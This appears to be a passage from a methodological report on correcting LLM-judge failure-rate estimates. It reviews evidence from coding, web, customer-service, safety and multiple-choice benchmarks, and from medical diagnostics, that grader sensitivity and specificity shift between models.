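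The first set of simulations varied the grader's J on one model while keeping J on the other 0.05 higher. The raw comparison was biased at every value of J, though only slightly when J was highest. Intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference less often than they should have, even at moderate values of J, and the bias grew as J fell. Using each model's own labels avoided much of this bias.

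The second set fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the two values were equal, the shared correction did better than the raw comparison, which greatly understates the true difference when the grader is this weak. The shared correction's bias grew steadily as the gap in J widened. By the time the gap reached 0.3, it was more biased than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

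For example, if the true failure rate is 35% for the old model and 30% for the new one, the true improvement is five points. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 has a J of 0.3. If those rates hold for both models, the flag rate falls from 45.5% to 44%, and dividing the 1.5-point difference by 0.3 recovers the true improvement. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80 on the new model, its J is 0.6 and its flag rate is 38%. The raw improvement is then 7.5 points, which is too large by half. The shared correction still divides by 0.3, so it turns the 7.5 points into 25.

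These simulations are relatively mild because sensitivity and specificity move together, so their effects partly cancel. But they use a difference in J as large as 0.3, and whether real graders differ that much between models has to be measured. Fiedler found gaps of about that size in one subject of a benchmark case study, where the shared correction indicated with high confidence that the wrong model was better.

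## How much do grader error rates differ between models?

Fiedler calls Rogan–Gladen calibration "judge-centric" because it uses one pair of error rates for every model. Researchers can test whether those rates stay the same across models by running one grader on labelled outputs from several models. In these tests, the grader's sensitivity has often differed between models by 20 percentage points or more, although some comparisons found little or no difference.

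Most of this evidence compares models from different companies, models of different sizes, or the same text in different styles, rather than successive versions of the same model. The main exception is Li's study of AI agents, which does include successive versions.

### Successive versions of coding agents

Li used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the project's own tests decide whether it works. The 35 agents all ran on the same simple framework, with different models or settings, and failed on between 22% and 80% of 250 issues. Three language models graded about 8,700 patches each, seeing the issue and the patch but not the tests. With failure as the positive class, their error rates were:

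| Grader | Median sensitivity | Range over 35 agents | Median specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.925 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.905 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.98 | 0.78 |

The extremes are partly due to chance, since the strongest agents had few failures to grade. But there was also a clear trend with ability. On the same issues, sensitivity was 21 to 26 percentage points lower for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Specificity rose with ability, because the graders passed more of the stronger agents' working patches. Both changes reduce the number of flags, so together they make a correction based on a weaker agent underestimate a stronger agent's failure rate.

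The same trend appeared in eight agents that attempted the same issues on a different framework, OpenHands. Sensitivity was 18 to 28 points lower for the top four than for the bottom four.

Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before any grading. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the other eight changed the settings, the framework or the model variant. For each pair and grader, Li estimated how much the change in the flag rate differed from the change expected if the grader's error rates had stayed constant. On average, the new version's flag rate was 6.8 percentage points lower than expected. The difference was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations of pair and grader, compared with about one if error rates had been constant.

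For example, the failure rate fell by 4 points from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. At these graders' typical J, the flag rate should have fallen by one or two points, but it fell by 10 to 16.

A shortfall of 6.8 points is roughly the δ in the error formula, so dividing it by J gives the error in the corrected rate. The graders' median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the new version's corrected failure rate is 18 to 36 points too low. The running example's grader is much better, with a J of 0.88, and the same shortfall would make its corrected rate 7.7 points too low.

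Some of the shortfall arises because agents fail on different issues. The graders' miss rate was 38 to 48 points higher on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that every other agent had solved. A stronger agent fails mostly on the hard issues, so a grader's overall sensitivity to its failures is lower even if the grader is equally sensitive to every agent's failures on a given issue. Li estimated that differences in which issues the agents failed on accounted for 3.5 points of error in a typical comparison, and that differences between the agents themselves accounted for 6.4. Both distort a correction that uses old error rates.

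The labels in this study came from tests rather than human review, and tests are sometimes wrong. Li had GPT-5.5 review 489 patches, showing it the project's own fix but not the test results. Its verdicts differed from the tests' on 23% of the failing patches that at least two graders had passed, and on 49% of the passing patches that most graders had flagged. Some apparent grader errors are therefore probably label errors. However, its verdicts differed no more often on strong agents' failures than on weak agents', so label errors don't seem to explain the trend. The agents' own accounts of their work don't seem to explain it either, because the graders hadn't seen them, and adding them in a separate experiment had no measurable effect on how many failures the graders missed.

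### Web and customer-service agents

Li also analysed 1,106 attempts at web tasks by four agents. Human experts had labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The agents were different models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so this comparison is between model families. The differences were smaller than for coding. On the same tasks, the 15 graders' average sensitivity was 6.7 points higher for failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, than for failures by the other agents. It was 5.0 points lower for failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent.

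Individual graders varied more. One version of GPT-4o as a grader had a sensitivity between 0.82 and 0.95, depending on the agent. Suppose its specificity was 0.78 for every agent, close to the average for these graders. An evaluator who applied the 0.95 measured on one agent to another with a true sensitivity of 0.82 would report a failure rate of about 57% when the true rate was 70%. At a true rate of 1%, the same mistake would lower the estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

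Differences in specificity can be just as large. In a third data set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each handled the same 155 customer-service tasks four times, and the final state of a database determined whether each attempt succeeded. Three of the four graders were 17 to 23 percentage points less sensitive to Claude's failures than to GPT-4o's. For the fourth, GPT-6 Sol, the main difference between the two models was in specificity, which was 23 points lower for Claude.

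Much of that gap came from one rule in the written policy, which told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful retail ones. GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it flagged Claude's successful conversations, but the database check did not test for it. Whether these flags were mistakes depends on whether breaking the rule counts as a failure.

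If it doesn't, a correction based on GPT-4o's conversations won't work on Claude's. Claude failed 29% of its retail attempts, so a 23-point drop in specificity would falsely flag about another 16% of all conversations. GPT-6 Sol's J on the retail tasks was only 0.11, and dividing by it would push the corrected failure rate above 100%. Even with a J of 0.88, the corrected rate would be about 18 points too high.

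### When the grader makes the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied a much larger set of models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models on HELM both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

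Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders by treating each one's answers as the answer key. Such a grader passes a wrong answer if it made the same mistake, and flags a right answer if it got the question wrong. The graders generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those that shared the grader's company or architecture, and underrated more accurate ones.

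A made-up example shows how this changes the error rates. The grader gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and when both it and a model are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| Per 1,000 questions | Weaker old model | Stronger new model |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 400 | 100 |
| Model and grader both wrong | 150 | 80 |
| Same wrong answer, so the grader passes it | 90 | 48 |
| Model right but grader wrong, so the grader flags it | 50 | 120 |
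| All flags | 360 | 172 |
| Sensitivity | 0.775 | 0.52 |
| Specificity | 0.917 | 0.867 |

The grader measures a failure rate of 36% for the old model, whose true rate is 40%, and 17.2% for the new model, whose true rate is 10%. Correcting the new model's measured rate with the old sensitivity and specificity gives 12.8%, which is closer to the true rate but still 2.8 points too high.

A grader with fixed sensitivity and specificity overrates models on the weak side of its crossing point and underrates those on the strong side, so this pattern alone doesn't show that error rates differ between models. The results for models related to the grader are better evidence. If the error rates were fixed, two models with the same failure rate would get the same flag rate, apart from chance. A grader that flags a related model less often than an equally accurate unrelated one must have a different sensitivity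 or specificity for the two.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. If the new model and the grader in the example shared both, the grader would pass about 11 more of the new model's failures. The new model's corrected failure rate would then fall by 1.6 points, which would happen to bring it closer to the true rate.

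More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even without a family connection. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on questions both got wrong rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13 on HELM. An upgrade can therefore make a model's remaining mistakes more like the grader's. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly known connection, yet both got the same 22% or so of HELM questions wrong. They gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of those questions, so either model would be nearly useless for finding the other's failures.

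Kim and colleagues advise evaluators to calibrate every grader-model pair against correct answers. But their graders never read the answers they were marking, and a grader that checks a model's reasoning might notice a mistake it would have made itself.

### Graders trained on older models

Some graders are language models that a developer has trained further on labelled examples. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied how well such graders judge outputs from models newer than the ones that supplied their training examples. They trained three models as graders, using three training methods for each, and tested them on competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro. The four older models whose outputs they used failed 74% to 83% of the mathematics problems, and the five newer ones failed 50% to 58%.

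In mathematics, all nine graders trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers. Training on newer answers instead always improved performance on them, by up to 7.6 points. Continuing to train an old grader on newer answers recovered much of the loss. Graders trained on newer answers did about as well on older answers as graders trained on the older ones, and occasionally better.

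The older and newer groups include some successive generations, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 at the same size. But Singh and colleagues report results for whole groups, and some of the newer models are also much larger, so the results don't isolate the effect of an update.

They can't be converted into an error in the corrected rate either. Each test showed the grader one right and one wrong answer from the same model and asked which was better, so the score measures neither sensitivity nor specificity. The conversion would need both separately, because when failures are rare, a change in specificity distorts the corrected rate far more than an equal change in sensitivity.

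Nearly all the graders also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the answers came from the same models. So if an evaluator introduces a new model and new test questions together, both may change the grader's error rates.

### Safety graders on different models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four graders that decide whether a response to a harmful request is itself harmful. The responses came from two sizes of Gemma, one Llama and one Qwen. People labelled 6,642 responses, and the analysis used 2,746 of them, chosen so that half of those from each model were harmful.

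When half the cases are failures, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. For plain harmful requests, a grader from the HarmBench safety benchmark was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Its J was therefore about −0.10 on Llama and up to about 0.16 on Gemma. The Llama value can't sensibly be used for correction because the grader did slightly worse than chance. With a J of 0.16, each unexplained flag would add about six nonexistent failures.

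These figures are worse than an evaluator would normally see, because another automated grader had already flagged every response in the data set, which left out most of the easiest acceptable responses, such as plain refusals. The number of responses is also modest, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points either way if the groups were of average size. The comparison is between model families and sizes, not versions, and it doesn't repeat Li's pattern, since the graders were slightly less accurate on the smaller models' responses.

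### The same content in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the outputs. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe responses as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so any change in a grader's error rates came from the style.

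Stories had the largest effect on the graders' error rates. The table shows the change for each grader. It also shows what would happen if an evaluator used error rates measured on the original responses to correct the failure rate of a model that wrote only stories.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate (truth: 30%) | Corrected rate (truth: 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.78 → 0.86 | 10.6% | −11.4% |
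| ShieldGemma | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 4.5% | −14.4% |
| WildGuard | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 21.6% | −6.0% |
| Llama Guard | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 35.7% | 8.1% |

Three of the graders flagged fewer stories of both kinds, so their corrected rates are far too low. Llama Guard flagged more, and its corrected rates are too high. Switching graders could therefore change the same model's corrected rate from 4.5% to 35.7%.

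The errors in the table are probably larger than a normal update would cause, since few updates turn every response into a story. If a tenth of the new model's harmful responses and a tenth of its safe ones became stories, the errors would be a tenth as large, and HarmBench would give 28.1% instead of 30%. The sample is also small. A change of 0.06 in specificity is three responses out of 50, and at a failure rate of 1% nearly all of the error depends on those three.

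### Small differences

Bullet points changed the graders' error rates much less. Sensitivity moved by at most 0.02, or one response, for all four graders. At a true failure rate of 30%, the corrected failure rate would be off by less than two points for three graders. For the HarmBench grader, it would be 7 points too low, because specificity rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

Some of Li's comparisons also found little difference. Among the graders of web tasks, only 5 of the 14 language models had error rates that differed detectably across the four agents, and the error rates on GPT-4o's attempts were nearly the same as on the other agents' attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 graded 87% of the coding patches before an outage stopped it, and its error rates changed detectably in 7 of the 20 version pairs. On the customer-service tasks, error rates did not differ detectably between the two agents when a conversation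 counted as a success only if at least three of the four graders passed it, because the graders' biases partly cancelled out. A majority vote didn't remove the differences between coding agents, where the graders' biases were in the same direction.

Departures that weren't detectable could still be large. With 250 issues, a typical test in Li's study had an 80% chance of detecting a departure of 8.4 points in the flag rate, and would often have missed smaller ones. For a grader with a J of 0.25, a departure of 8.4 points would make the corrected rate wrong by 34 points.

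Reusing the old rates may not be safe even when a model's failure rate has barely changed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested a similar idea across tasks. They adjusted graders' probability scores to be accurate on one task and applied the same adjustment to another. The difference in accuracy between the tasks correlated only weakly with how badly the adjustment worked, at 0.25, which could have been due to chance. When they replaced the small model that had written the answers with another, the correlation dropped to 0.09.

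Grader error rates can also change when a system is updated, as they did in one of Li's version pairs. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the second had a higher reasoning setting and a newer framework. The failure rate rose only from 28.8% to 29.2%, yet the share of patches flagged by GPT-6 Sol fell by 9.6 points, give or take about 6, and the share flagged by GPT-5 mini fell by 8 points. These were among the largest errors in the study. If each grader's J for the old version was close to that grader's median, correcting with the old error rates would put the new version's failure rate at about 3.5% using GPT-6 Sol and below zero using GPT-5 mini.

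## How far off were corrected rates when the truth was known?

Researchers who have labels for two models can test a transferred correction. They correct the new model's flag rate with the grader's error rates on the old model, then compare the result with the new model's true failure rate. In the most detailed test of this kind, the corrected rate was off by 17 percentage points on average and by 52 at worst. The raw flag rate was closer to the true rate in five of eight cases.

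### An incumbent and a challenger

Fiedler ran this test on the biology, mathematics, law and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The questions are multiple choice, so the answer key shows which answers fail. Two small open models answered the questions. Qwen 2.5 7B was the incumbent, whose answers already had labels, and Gemma 3 12B was the challenger, whose answers had none. Fiedler chose these models because they perform similarly on these subjects.

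The graders were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each read the question and a model's reasoning, without the letter of the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Fiedler picked a third of the questions at random for calibration and tested on the rest, about 480 questions in biology and 640 to 860 in each other subject. He measured each grader's sensitivity and specificity on Qwen's calibration answers and used these values to correct the flag rates of both models.

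### How 23% became 76%

In biology, Gemma 3 failed 23.4% of the test questions. The grader, Mistral Large, flagged 30.1% of Gemma's answers as failures, which was 6.7 points too high. Correcting that rate with the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers gave 75.6% (95% interval 55.6% to 100%), which was 52.2 points too high.

Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, a drop of 24 points in specificity. Its sensitivity was low for both models, at 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma 3. The table shows how many flags to expect at Gemma 3's true failure rate, using the sensitivity and specificity measured on each model's answers.

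| Per 10,000 Gemma 3 answers | Flags predicted by Qwen's error rates | Flags predicted by Gemma 3's own |
|---|---|---|
| 2,340 failures | 924 | 814 |
| 7,660 acceptable answers | 92 | 1,946 |
| Total | 1,016 | 2,760 |

The difference is 1,744 flags. J on Qwen's answers was 0.383, so each unexplained flag adds 2.6 nonexistent failures, and the corrected rate should be 45.5 points too high. The drop in specificity alone would have made it 48.4 points too high, but the drop in sensitivity lowered it by 2.9 points.

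The actual error was 52 points because Mistral Large flagged 30.1% of test answers, 2.5 points more than expected from Gemma 3's calibration answers. This gap could easily be chance, but the correction divides it by 0.383, which adds another 6.5 points to the error.

Gemma 4 31B did little better as a grader, even though it is from the same family as Gemma 3. Its specificity was 0.975 on Qwen's answers and 0.746 on Gemma 3's. It flagged 33.3% of Gemma 3's answers, and the correction raised this to 58.3%.

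Both graders had the same low specificity for Gemma 3, so the cause is probably Gemma 3's answers rather than a quirk of one grader. Some of the graders' "errors" may be defensible, because the answer key covers only the final letter, whereas the graders judged the reasoning. A grader could reasonably flag a correct answer that rested on thin reasoning. But an evaluator who wants to know how often the final answer is wrong would still get a corrected rate of 76% or 58%.

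### Mathematics, law and engineering

The graders' error rates change less in the other subjects, and not always in the same direction. The last column gives the error that the published rates predict for Gemma 3's corrected failure rate.

| Subject and grader | Sensitivity, Qwen → Gemma 3 | Specificity, Qwen → Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | Predicted error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.395 → 0.348 | 0.988 → 0.746 | 0.38 | +46 |
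| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.553 → 0.435 | 0.975 → 0.746 | 0.53 | +28 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.569 → 0.509 | 0.947 → 0.887 | 0.52 | +6 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.752 → 0.764 | 0.919 → 0.878 | 0.67 | +5 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.342 → 0.279 | 0.842 → 0.862 | 0.18 | −26 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.637 → 0.624 | 0.850 → 0.768 | 0.49 | +4 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.796 → 0.637 | 0.650 → 0.705 | 0.45 | −26 |
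| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.915 → 0.891 | 0.512 → 0.475 | 0.43 | 0 |

These are the failure rates for Gemma 3 on the test questions:

| Subject and grader | True | Raw | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 23.4% | 30.1% | 75.6% | 55.6–100% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 23.4% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 45.4–76.5% |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 26.2% | 22.4% | 33.2% | 25.5–42.9% |
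| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 24.7–38.2% |
| Law, Mistral Large | 66.6% | 27.7% | 64.9% | 35.0–100% |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 66.6% | 52.0% | 76.2% | 64.2–89.8% |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 60.7% | 52.4% | 39.0% | 21.9–52.6% |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 60.9% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 49.4–74.7% |

In engineering, the corrected estimate was off mainly because Mistral Large's sensitivity fell by 16 points. Its specificity rose, but that mattered less because most engineering answers fail. Both changes reduced the number of flags, and the correction moved the estimate from 8 points too low to 22 points too low.

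The correction did best with the worst grader, Mistral Large, which caught only 28% of Gemma 3's failures in law. The raw count was 39 points too low, while the corrected rate was within two points of the truth. This was luck, because two large errors nearly cancelled. The change in error rates should have put the corrected rate 26 points too low. But Mistral Large also flagged 27.7% of the test answers, instead of the 23.2% expected from Gemma 3's calibration answers, and dividing that difference by a J of 0.18 added almost as much back. The interval, from 35% to 100%, better reflects what the evaluator could have known.

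Qwen's own results serve as a control, since its error rates came from its own answers. Averaging the absolute errors over the eight cases gives:

| Average error over eight cases | Raw | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Corrected with the model's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (incumbent) | 12.8 points | 5.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Gemma 3 (challenger) | 12.5 points | 16.8 points | 11.0 points |

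The correction more than halved the average error for Qwen but increased it for Gemma 3. Gemma 3's rates were still 11 points off when Fiedler used Gemma 3's own labels, so transfer isn't the only problem. In biology, for instance, Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3 was 0.09, and the interval based on Gemma 3's own labels ran from 0% to 100%.

The averages also depend heavily on biology. In the other three subjects, Gemma 3's transferred correction was off by 7.9 points on average and the raw count by 13.9. But the correction was closer to the truth in only three of those six cases, and without Mistral Large's lucky result in law, both average errors would be about 9 points. An evaluator with no labels for Gemma 3 couldn't have known when correcting would help.

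### Reversed rankings and false differences

Gemma 3's true failure rate in biology was 4.8 points below Qwen's, but both graders' raw counts put it about 12 points above. The shared correction widened that false gap to 33 points with Mistral Large as the grader (interval 19 to 49) and 22 points with Gemma 4 (12 to 34). A company relying on either corrected figure would have confidently rejected the better model.

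In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, with true failure rates of 26.2% and 26.5%. The shared correction showed Gemma 3 trailing by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. In engineering, the error with Mistral Large as grader favored Gemma 3. Gemma 3's true lead was 1.2 points, but its raw lead was 9.3 and its corrected lead was 20.8, with an interval from 12 to 32.

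Some raw comparisons were accurate only because the grader's errors cancelled out. Mistral Large's flag rates in law were 39 points too low for both models, so the difference between them was 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. An evaluator who looked only at the difference could not have known that the grader was missing most failures.

Fiedler's proposed warning sign, the difference in J between the two models, worked in biology. The grader's J was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 with Mistral Large and 0.35 lower with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero by a wide margin. In mathematics and engineering, the difference gave no clear warning because all the intervals included zero.

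Sensitivity and specificity were more informative separately than combined in J. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval for the difference in specificity (−0.10 to −0.02) excluded zero, while the interval for the difference in J (−0.25 to 0.02) included it. Sensitivity is harder to measure when there are few failures to label, and its uncertainty obscured the change in specificity in J. In engineering, the 0.16 drop in sensitivity was also clear on its own, but a rise in specificity partly offset it in J. Evaluators should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J.

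All of these checks need labels for the challenger, which the evaluator in Fiedler's scenario doesn't have. Even the clear warning in biology would have appeared only after someone had labelled some of Gemma 3's answers.

### A test without transfer

Lee and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test is the best-known validation of the correction for automated graders, and its results look much more favourable. Its intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. However, the test calibrated the grader separately for each of the six models, using a random 10% of that model's comparisons for calibration and the other 90% for testing, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

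Both parts of each split therefore had the same mix of opponents and prompts. The grader's error rates differed between them only by chance, so the invariance assumption held by design. The test shows that the formula and its intervals work on real verdicts when the assumption is true. To test whether error rates transfer between models, the researchers would have had to correct, for example, GPT-4's win rate with error rates from Vicuna's comparisons.

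Even without transfer, the correction didn't always improve the ranking of the six models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the corrected win rates gave the right order in 37 of 100 splits, and the raw rates in none. With GPT-4.1, correction reduced the number of splits with the right order from 86 to 46, because the noise from the small calibration sets outweighed the reduction in bias. When Lee and colleagues put 40% of the comparisons in the calibration set, the corrected rates gave the right order in 75 splits and the raw rates in 61.

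### Agents that take different routes

A newer test isolates the opposite case, in which the calibration data are plentiful but come from the wrong mixture of records. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) built a partly simulated benchmark with four AI agents. Each attempt at a task left a record of the agent's actions, and the grader's accuracy depended on the kind of record. The grader treated identical records alike, whichever agent had produced them, but the agents produced different mixtures of records.

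The researchers corrected the success rates using the grader's exact error rates on the calibration mixture, so small samples couldn't explain the errors that remained. The corrected rates were still wrong by 16.8 points on average, and the largest bias for any agent was 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and none of the 250 runs put the four agents in the right order. Using the exact error rates for each kind of record reduced the average error to 1.8 points, which confirms that the mixture was the problem.

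Evaluators would need many labels to estimate those separate rates. In another simulation, with 48 kinds of record, Ameur and colleagues found that a kind-by-kind correction was off by an average of 18.8 points with 600 calibration labels and 7.7 points with 4,800.

Designers choose how much simulated agents differ, so these results show how badly a transferred correction can fail but not its typical error. Ameur and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of real web agents with expert labels, which they didn't rerun. It calibrated the grader on all the agents but one, then corrected the failure rate of the one left out. The corrected rates ranged from 9.7 points too low to 18.6 points too high. In the same analysis, specificity fell steeply as attempts got longer. Three graders passed 84% to 88% of successful attempts in the shortest third but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length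 itself may not have caused the drop, since long attempts may differ in other ways.

### Product reviews under several kinds of shift

The largest controlled experiments come from research on quantification. González and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise positive Amazon reviews and then estimated the share of positive reviews in new samples of 500. Star ratings supplied the true labels. The researchers chose which reviews went into each sample so that they could create one kind of shift at a time.

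In the label shift tests, only the share of positive reviews changed. When that share differed by about 30 points between the training and test data, the raw count was off by 9 points on average and adjusted classify-and-count by about 6. When it differed by 50 points, the raw count was off by 17 points and adjusted classify-and-count by 9.

A few very large errors inflated the average for the adjusted count. They occurred when only 2% of the training reviews belonged to one of the classes, which made the error rates hard to estimate. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the estimated J was below 0.05. Evaluators who study rare failures normally have similarly lopsided data.

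To create a kind of covariate shift, the researchers varied the mix of book and electronics reviews. The table shows average errors in percentage points when half the training reviews were positive and the training data had a larger share of electronics reviews than the test data. In the most extreme case, all the training reviews were of electronics and all the test reviews were of books.

| Positive share in test data | Same mix: raw / adjusted | Mix differs by half: raw / adjusted | Complete switch: raw / adjusted |
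|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 6.9 |
| 50% | 1.4 / 1.8 | 2.1 / 2.9 | 10.7 / 14.7 |
| 75% | 6.8 / 1.9 | 9.3 / 3.8 | 23.1 / 22.5 |

When the mix differed by half and the positive share had also changed, the adjusted count's error stayed below 4 points and was less than half that of the raw count. When the mix changed completely, the adjusted count's error rose to between 7 and 23 points, and it was no longer more accurate than the raw count. When the positive share hadn't changed, adjusting made the estimate slightly worse for every mix in the table.

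In another experiment, González and colleagues added or removed only positive book reviews, which made up two thirds of the positive reviews in the training data. This changed the mix of positive reviews but not of negative ones, similar to a model update that removes one kind of failure and leaves another. Compared with the results under label shift, the adjusted count was less accurate and the raw count was more accurate.

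The raw count improved by accident. It would normally have overstated the share of positives as they became rarer, but most of the remaining positives were now electronics reviews, which the classifier missed more often, and these misses offset the overcount. The researchers concluded that adjusting can do harm when the make-up of a class changes. They also changed the star rating that counted as positive, so that the same review could belong to a different class. Every method got worse as the difference between the old and new definitions grew.

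The classifiers in these experiments had learned from the same reviews that supplied their error rates, so a new mix of products was unfamiliar to them. A general-purpose language model used as a grader doesn't learn its task from the old model's outputs, so a change of mix may affect it less.

### Larger models, updates and rare failures

Fiedler's models are small, come from different companies and write their reasoning in different ways. An update to a single model might change the grader's error rates much less. His results show that a transferred correction can fail badly on real answers, but they can't show how often it fails after an update. Li's study of coding agents is closer to that situation. In that study, correcting with the previous version's error rates was nearly always worse than not correcting, but the study covers one kind of task and takes its labels from software tests.

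The graders were also weak, with a J between 0.18 and 0.67 on Qwen's answers. With a better grader, the same mismatch produces a smaller error. In biology, the surplus of flags produced a predicted error of 46 points, but it would have produced an error of 20 points at the running example's J of 0.88.

The models failed 23% to 69% of the questions, far more than the assistant in the running example. Differences in specificity would matter more if failures were rarer. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity were both 6 points lower for Gemma 3, and the effects of these changes partly cancelled out. If Gemma 3 had failed only 1% of the time, the same changes would have made the corrected failure rate about 12%.

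## What has medicine learned about reusing test error rates?

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published their estimator, which relies on a test's error rates. The same year, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a clinical study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if its participants, with or without the disease, cover too narrow a range. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, credit them with first describing the spectrum effect, the variation in a test's sensitivity and specificity between groups of people. A test validated on severe cases and healthy volunteers will usually do worse on mild cases and on people with other, similar conditions.

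### The spectrum effect

Doctors often diagnose a disease by setting a cutoff on a continuous scale. For example, a person has diabetes if their fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. Every measurement has error, so a person whose true level is 7.1 could easily test below the cutoff, while a person at 12 almost never will. Sensitivity therefore depends on what share of people with diabetes are close to the cutoff, and specificity depends on what share of people without diabetes are close to it. Related conditions also cause false positives. A blood marker for heart failure, for instance, can be high in people with kidney failure.

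Usher-Smith and colleagues give a made-up example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.97. A second study tests the general population, where 10% have an infection, and finds a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.92. There, 14.4% of people would test positive, and correcting that figure with the first study's sensitivity and specificity would give an infection rate of 12.1% instead of 10%. The error is small only because the extra false positives and the extra missed cases partly cancel. If 1% had an infection and the second study's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the corrected rate would be 6.0%.

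The hospital study in this example has a case–control design, meaning the researchers chose the sick and the healthy separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, warns that such studies tend to include people whose disease status is clearer than that of patients in a clinic. An evaluator who builds a calibration set from planted errors and error-free outputs is using the same design.

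The spectrum effect often has a predictable direction. When a whole population becomes healthier, the remaining cases tend to be closer to the line between sick and healthy, so sensitivity falls, while healthy people tend to be further from it, so specificity rises. In Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulation of such a shift, both rates varied by about 30%. Li's graders showed the same pattern on stronger coding agents, so correcting with the old error rates tended to underestimate how often the improved agents failed.

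### How much accuracy varies with prevalence

In 2013, Leeflang and colleagues measured how test accuracy varies with prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. They took 23 meta-analyses, each combining at least ten studies of one medical test, for a total of 416 studies, and modelled sensitivity and specificity together for each test. In eight of the meta-analyses, sensitivity, specificity or both changed with prevalence to a statistically significant degree, and in all eight specificity was lower where the disease was more common. Sensitivity showed no consistent direction overall. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points.

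One of the largest changes was for CT scans that look for blood clots in the lungs. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 0.98 and specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.58. If researchers used the high-prevalence error rates to correct the low-prevalence result, they would estimate a prevalence of −40% instead of 25%. Doing the reverse would give 129% instead of 82%.

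The average effect was much smaller. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence, and by less for tests with a specificity close to 1. If the running example's grader followed the average trend, its specificity would rise from 0.980 to 0.981 as the failure rate fell from 4% to 1%, and the corrected rate would be 0.87%. An evaluator could accept that error, but it would be much larger for a grader that behaves like the CT scan.

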